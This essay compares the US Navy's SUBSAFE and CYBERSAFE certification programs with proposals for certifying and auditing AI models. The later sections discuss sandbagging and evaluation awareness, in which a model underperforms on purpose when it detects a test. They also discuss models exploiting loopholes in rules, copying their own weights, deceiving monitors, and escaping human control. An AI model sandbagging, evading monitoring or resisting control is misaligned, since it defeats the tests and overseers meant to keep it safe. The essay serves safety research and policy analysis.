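The Navy itself tried to copy SUBSAFE in 2015 with CYBERSAFE, a program to protect its computer systems. According to the U.S. Navy's *CYBERSAFE Program Initial Operational Capability Message* (2015), the Navy had found compromises in its networks and vulnerabilities in its ships and weapons, and the fleet had scored poorly in cybersecurity inspections. CYBERSAFE would give the most important systems protection beyond the Navy's ordinary security rules.

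CYBERSAFE borrowed SUBSAFE's aim of "maximum reasonable assurance", its focus on a limited set of critical components and its plan for both certification and functional audits. *From Subs to Cyber* (Elliott, Vyas and Lazarski, 2016), written by CYBERSAFE's directors, described three grades: A for mission-critical systems, B for mission-essential systems and C for everything else. Program offices would grade their systems and apply the security controls for each grade, with special sets for A and B drawn from national standards. The Navy also planned control points that could isolate part of a network after a breach, and compared them to a ship's watertight compartments.

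The first trial, in November 2015, used a shipboard networking system. The Navy wanted to know whether it could put the new controls in place using its existing engineering procedures. According to CHIPS, the Navy's information technology magazine, reviewers also checked whether program managers knew how to identify, develop and certify CYBERSAFE solutions. The trial was closer to a functional audit than to a test of whether an attacker could get in.

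Unlike SUBSAFE, which does not cover whether a submarine can carry out its mission, CYBERSAFE existed to protect missions. This difference is important because tracing which pipes contain seawater is fairly easy, but determining which of thousands of connected computers a mission depends on is much harder. The Department of the Navy (2016) told the Navy and Marine Corps to identify these systems and coordinate their programs. Its policy divided oversight among several officials and did not give any one engineer or office sole power to approve exceptions.

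### What later reviews found

In 2019 a team commissioned by the Navy secretary found that the Navy and the Marine Corps had not settled on a common approach. For weapons platforms, the Navy was using CYBERSAFE and the Marine Corps was using the Defense Department's general Risk Management Framework, according to Federal News Network. The team also found high-risk systems that had received five or more waivers to stay connected to the Navy's network. It wrote that the waived state had become the "de-facto standard" for those systems. It is unclear whether any of them were CYBERSAFE systems, but the Navy was tolerating routine waivers, a habit the Columbia board had criticized at NASA.

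The team credited the task force that created CYBERSAFE with securing some systems on ships and other platforms. But it judged that, overall, the Navy's initiatives had not changed its cybersecurity culture enough, according to C4ISRNET's *Here's what's different about the Navy's new cybersecurity review* (2019).

In November 2023 the U.S. Navy merged CYBERSAFE into its general cybersecurity program. The new instruction kept the goal of maximum reasonable assurance for critical systems. The merger may mean that CYBERSAFE had become normal practice, or that it had failed to become a separate discipline. SUBSAFE still has its own manual and office.

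A February 2025 audit by the DoD Inspector General (2025) found that the Navy Department had made minimal progress in fixing known cyber vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. Officials could not document some of the actions they said they had taken, and the department had not clearly established who owned the affected assets. SUBSAFE's signed records and assigned responsibilities are meant to prevent these problems. However, the audit did not evaluate CYBERSAFE.

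No public evidence shows whether CYBERSAFE made Navy systems harder to break into. The Navy could test this by having its own hackers attack similar systems with and without the extra controls, or the same systems before and after certification.

### Constant updates and determined attackers

SUBSAFE already covers some software. On the Seawolf class, the crew could disconnect the steering computers and switch to hydraulic controls. For the Virginia class, Navy laboratories independently checked the critical code, although NASA noted that the checkers worked within the development team's structure. This software has a defined job on one kind of ship, and the crew can watch what the submarine does.

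Networked systems need far more frequent changes. A certified valve can stay closed until its next inspection, and opening it without a good reason only adds risk. Software can become unsafe without being changed, when someone discovers a flaw in it. The Department of the Navy's 2019 review named failure to install updates as one of the main causes of cyber incidents. Requiring a slow recertification for every update could leave a known hole open for longer, but if updates skipped recertification, the certificate would soon describe software the Navy no longer ran.

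One way around this is to certify a common platform and then control what runs on it. The 2019 team praised a Navy project that used already certified systems to deliver new software to ships within a day. This approach leaves less to recheck, but a flaw in the shared platform could affect every ship that uses it.

Attackers create a different problem because they can study the security controls and look for a way around them. Water pressure also exposes a submarine's weakest joint, since it acts on all of them at once, but it does not adapt to the design, and engineers know the pressure at test depth and can build in a margin. Evidence that a system met last year's requirements may be of little use in judging whether it can withstand a new attack.

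The 2019 team wanted sailors to protect information as they protect a ship's watertight integrity. But it also urged the Navy to move beyond compliance and judge cybersecurity by results, after finding that compliance often meant asking a question and ticking a box. SUBSAFE auditors go further by inspecting the work and demanding evidence. For a system under attack, that evidence would have to include the results of attempts to break in, which the Navy would have to repeat regularly as the software and the attackers changed.

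## Applying SUBSAFE to AI development

AI developers would face the same difficulties as CYBERSAFE, because they update their systems often and have to expect deliberate misuse. They also have a problem that CYBERSAFE does not, which is that their engineers can explain only a little of how a modern AI model works. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model does well at its tasks, so nobody designs its inner workings part by part.

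### SUBSAFE in AI safety writing

Few writers on AI safety seem to discuss SUBSAFE by name. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) does, in a comparison of nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. It presents SUBSAFE as unusually strict. The Navy certifies a submarine because it meets fixed requirements, and does not accept an estimate that failure is unlikely as evidence. The paper's account draws on Nancy Leveson's 2012 book *Engineering a Safer World*, whose closing chapter presents SUBSAFE as a success.

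All five industries combine fixed requirements with estimates of probability, and Touzet and colleagues want AI developers to do the same. For the most serious hazards, they call for proof that the probability of harm is zero. The Navy requires less of SUBSAFE, whose "maximum reasonable assurance" is not a guarantee. Their example of submarine engineers using probabilities is a poor guide to SUBSAFE because it comes from a study of battery fires on conventional submarines, and SUBSAFE does not cover fire.

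They doubt that current AI could pass such a test anyway. A model has no components that engineers can evaluate separately, and nobody can write a complete list of the accidents it might cause. It may also find ways around a safety rule.

Other writers recommend related ideas without relying on SUBSAFE. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on military accidents, mentions the Navy's submarine community as an example of a high-reliability organization, one that runs dangerous technology with very few accidents. Research on such organizations is mostly about culture and flexible authority, and it would apply to a crew as much as to a certification office. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) recommends internal and external audits and several layers of defense, which many industries use. To argue for SUBSAFE in particular, one has to work out how its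 rules would apply to a model.

### One model and one hazard

Suppose a developer wants to certify that its model cannot break into a well-defended company network without expert help. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) calls this an "inability" argument, because the model is safe only if it lacks the ability to do the harm. It is one form of safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence.

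The certification boundary would have to include everything that affects the model's ability to break into computer systems: the weights, the developer's standing instructions, the tools the model can use, the software that keeps it working through a long task, and the limits on how long it can run. Systems that don't affect this ability, such as billing, would stay outside. Each item inside the boundary would have a version number, so an engineer could look up whether a planned change would alter it.

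On a submarine, the SUBSAFE boundary follows the pipes that carry seawater. Because a model's weights have no comparable layout, nobody can pick out the ones that matter for hacking and leave the rest outside the boundary. The developer therefore has to treat the whole set as one part.

The Navy certifies design, material, fabrication and testing, and an AI developer could keep signed records of all four. The design record would describe the attacks the developer considered. The material record would cover the training data and any earlier model the developer built on, and the fabrication record would hold the training code, settings and logs. The test record would include every attempted break-in, with the tools and time the model had. Testers would also need a version of the model without its safety training, since a user may find a way around its refusals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage,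 Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing such versions to find the worst case.

Even a clean test record may prove little. Suppose the model fails in all 300 attempts to break in. If those attempts are independent and typical of real use, the 95 percent upper limit on its success rate is about 1 percent. At that limit, 10,000 real attempts would produce about 100 break-ins. To lower that to one, the testers would need about 30,000 attempts without a success.

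For the sign-off, an engineer with technical authority over cyber risk would set the pass mark before testing began, and only that engineer could waive it. The product manager would assemble the evidence, and a separate safety office would audit it. The certifying official could not release the model until everyone's objections had been answered. As in the Navy, the official would probably work for an organization that wants the product delivered, so the arrangement would depend on the others being willing to refuse.

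### Fine-tuning and new tools

Six months later, the developer fine-tunes the model (trains it further on a smaller set of data) to make it better at programming. Under re-entry control, someone would have to authorize this beforehand and list the tests to repeat. Because the weights count as one part, even a light fine-tune reopens all of them. The developer might object that a few thousand examples of clean code could not have taught the model to hack. Portsmouth made the same kind of judgment when it did not test the pipes on Thresher that a bulging tank had moved.

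If the developer gives the model a command line and internet access without changing its weights, the old tests no longer support the claim, because they measured what the model could do without those tools. The testers have to repeat the attacks with the new tools connected.

Some of this is easier for a software developer than for a shipyard. The developer can keep the certified version in service while testing a changed copy, and can withdraw a tool at once if a problem appears.

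Deciding which changes should count is harder. Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate specify the model version, safety configuration and means of deployment it covers, and that it lapse or drop to a lower grade after a material change, but they acknowledge that there is no consensus on what is material. Under SUBSAFE, any work that disturbs a certified part counts, which is clear but expensive. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that the lightest kind of outside audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. A developer that changed its model every month and had each version audited would pay $3.6 million to $7.2 million a year. A leading company could afford that, but if each audit took more than a month, the next version would be ready before the auditors had finished. Most of the retesting would have to be automatic, with people checking the tests and investigating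 unexpected results.

### Company frameworks and assurance levels

Many AI companies already have written rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes templates for these rules. The *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, for companies behind the leading edge, includes capability thresholds, a process for testing models against them and a section on halting development and deployment. The *Safety Security Framework* covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Under this template, the company itself determines whether a risk is unacceptable, using test results, threat models, the likely harm and a safety margin.

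This resembles SUBSAFE in that the company decides in advance what would stop a release, but it differs in who holds the authority. A company that writes its own threshold, runs the test and interprets the result can also reinterpret the threshold when a release is due. Touzet and colleagues add that most published assessments measure only what a model can do. Whether anyone is harmed also depends on who uses the model, what they target and what defenses are in place.

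Brundage and colleagues would bring in outside auditors, and they define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | How the auditors work | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks, relying heavily on the company's statements | Abilities that take skill to draw out, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
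| AAL-2 | Months of gathering direct evidence, including a check that the tested model is the deployed one | Problems in areas they did not sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years, with full access to models, records and staff | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

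In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the best of current practice and recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. The audits they proposed would cover the whole company as well as individual models, much as the Navy's functional audits cover a whole shipyard. One reason is that a model can cause harm inside the company without reaching a customer.

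The false steel tests at Bradken suggest that copying the Navy's audits might get a developer no further than AAL-2, at least for suppliers' test records. An AAL-2 audit could miss a fraud like Bradken's because its auditors assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. AAL-3 auditors would have continuous access to internal records, and a comparison with internal records revealed the extent of Bradken's fraud.

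### If a company stops its own release

Suppose a company shelves a model a few weeks before its planned release because the model did badly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

A company that shelved a model because of a test result would have put the result ahead of its schedule, which Portsmouth did not do with Thresher's joints. But it would still have nothing like SUBSAFE, because the same company would have set the standard, run the tests and made the decision, and could have released the model anyway. It could also keep using the shelved model internally, whereas a submarine that fails certification stays in port. Certification modeled on SUBSAFE would therefore have to cover internal use too, and give someone outside the release team the power to stop that use.

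### Two properties instead of a whole mission

*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, by Steven Byrnes, gives the most detailed argument against borrowing from this kind of engineering. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do most things a capable person can. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, spent about six years as a physicist at an engineering firm, where colleagues worked on missile guidance and on an instrument for a probe to the sun. They knew exactly what each device had to do and in what conditions. They also understood each device well enough to predict its measurements, and compared those predictions with test data to find what they had overlooked.

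Byrnes's example of an AGI is one that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did. In 1994 nobody could have written a specification for running a cloud computing business, because no such business existed. An AGI would be valuable because it could do things its developers had not thought of. *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022) describes a milder form of the problem in existing AI. Engineers check ordinary software against an explicit specification, but much of an AI system's specification is implicit in its data.

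One possible reply is that SUBSAFE certifies only that a submarine is watertight and can recover from flooding, wherever the captain takes it. A commenter on Byrnes's post, using Leveson's methods, similarly argues that engineers need only specify the outcomes they want to avoid and the conditions that make those outcomes possible.

Byrnes argues that if a developer gives an AI a list of prohibitions, a clever AI that follows them to the letter will find loopholes. If the AI follows their spirit, the list is unnecessary, because "Don't do bad things" would work as well. He adds that in either case, nobody understands the AI well enough to be sure that it will comply.

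This objection is convincing for a rule like "don't break the law", which takes judgment to apply in every new situation, but less so for properties that resemble watertightness. A developer could require that the model be unable to copy its weights off the company's servers, and that operators be able to cut its computing power within a minute. Engineers can specify and test the networks, permissions and switches needed to meet these requirements. The second requirement also follows SUBSAFE by providing a safeguard in case the first fails.

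One remaining difficulty is that a capable model might look for flaws in the network, whereas seawater does not look for flaws in a valve. Another is that the model could do harm through actions it has permission to take, such as giving bad advice or writing faulty code. Narrow certification would therefore leave out much of what worries Byrnes, as SUBSAFE leaves out fire and collisions.

Choosing the properties is also difficult, because it requires listing the ways a poorly understood system could cause harm. SUBSAFE could start from a known danger, because flooding had already sunk submarines. *Certified Safe* (2024), a study of how regulators might approve AI models, notes that US aviation rules for transport airplanes contain thousands of detailed conditions, so the length of the list is not an obstacle in itself.

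*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes using mathematics to supply the missing understanding. Developers would write a formal safety specification and a model of the world, and a verifier would check that the AI's behavior met the specification. Where this worked, it would be stronger evidence than a SUBSAFE file. But the proof would be only as reliable as the model, and it is much harder to model everyone an AI might deal with than a pipe under pressure.

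### When the model recognizes the test

Unlike a steel sample, an AI model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. AI developers have reported signs of this ability, known as evaluation awareness, in their own models. Brundage and colleagues want auditors and companies to look for a related problem, sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms to avoid triggering a safety threshold.

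This undermines the arithmetic of the 300 attempts. If a model holds back whenever it detects a test, 30,000 attempts would be no better than 300, because they would all have the same fault. Checking more of Bradken's test cards would have failed for a similar reason. Unlike at Bradken, where somebody lied, the engineers who sign an AI test record may be honest.

Experts interviewed for *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024) said that certifiers check whether evidence meets a standard but have no process for checking whether it is correct. They were discussing tools that explain an AI's decisions. These tools can produce wrong explanations even when nobody intends to mislead. A developer that used them to check whether a model was deliberately underperforming would also have to validate the tools.

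Auditors can partly remedy this by keeping their test questions secret and making the tests resemble real use. They can also fine-tune a copy of the model to bring out abilities it may be hiding, and compare its behavior in tests with logs of ordinary work. These methods are more promising for assessing ability than intentions. If a fine-tuned copy breaks into the network, the claim that the model can't do so is false, regardless of how the original behaved. No similar test can rule out that a well-behaved model would act differently once the stakes were real. The safety case for that hazard would have to rest mainly on controls that work even if the model is uncooperative.

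### One navy and many companies

The Navy writes SUBSAFE's rules, buys the submarines and decides whether they may dive. AI companies compete with one another, sell to many customers and largely certify themselves. A company that spent three months on recertification could lose business to one that did not. Outside audits would help only if auditors could report bad news without putting their income at risk. Brundage and colleagues note that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. They want stricter limits on auditors' financial ties and urgent work on ways to pay auditors that do not depend on the companies being audited.

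A government could play part of the Navy's role by licensing models or refusing to buy uncertified ones. It could also run the development itself. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND report which found that companies may be unable to protect their weights from determined foreign states without government help. But the same paper quotes a congressional commission that in 2024 urged a program "dedicated to racing to" AGI, and such a program would have a single customer who wanted it finished quickly.

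The Navy was already the only customer for its submarines in 1963, and that did not protect Thresher. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) describes a later case, the V-22 Osprey aircraft. Under schedule pressure, the program ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, which then caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. The Soviet and Russian submarine force also had one customer, but its accident rate was much higher than that of the American force. After Thresher, the Navy added a group of people who could refuse a waiver and were not responsible for the schedule. A single AI company could create such a group without waiting for a regulator, but it would be hard to maintain if competitors gained from not having one.

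### Learning without losing a ship

The Navy wrote many of SUBSAFE's rules only after losing a submarine. Byrnes argues that developers may not get a second attempt with AGI, because the first time such systems can act freely in the world, they might gain power that nobody can take back. Testing at a smaller scale first would not necessarily help. If people feared that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, for example, they would learn little about the full-sized bomb from safely testing one with a tenth of the power.

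The Navy could have learned most of the lessons of Thresher without losing the submarine. The failed joint on USS Barbel and the ultrasonic tests on Thresher itself had already pointed to problems with the brazing, and a full-length ballast blow at the pier could have revealed the ice. The Navy also corrected SUBSAFE in the 1980s without losing a submarine first. Byrnes's own colleagues built an instrument that worked the first time it entered the sun's outer atmosphere, though they could not test it there beforehand.

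Those engineers understood heat and radiation well enough to predict what would happen in a place they could not test. Near misses are useful for the same reason, because the same physics applies to small and large leaks. AI developers may be able to learn from cyberattacks in a similar way, since failed and minor break-ins can show how a serious one would work. Loss of control is different because, as Touzet and colleagues point out, nobody can test it directly, and it is very hard to identify which observable behaviors would warn of it.
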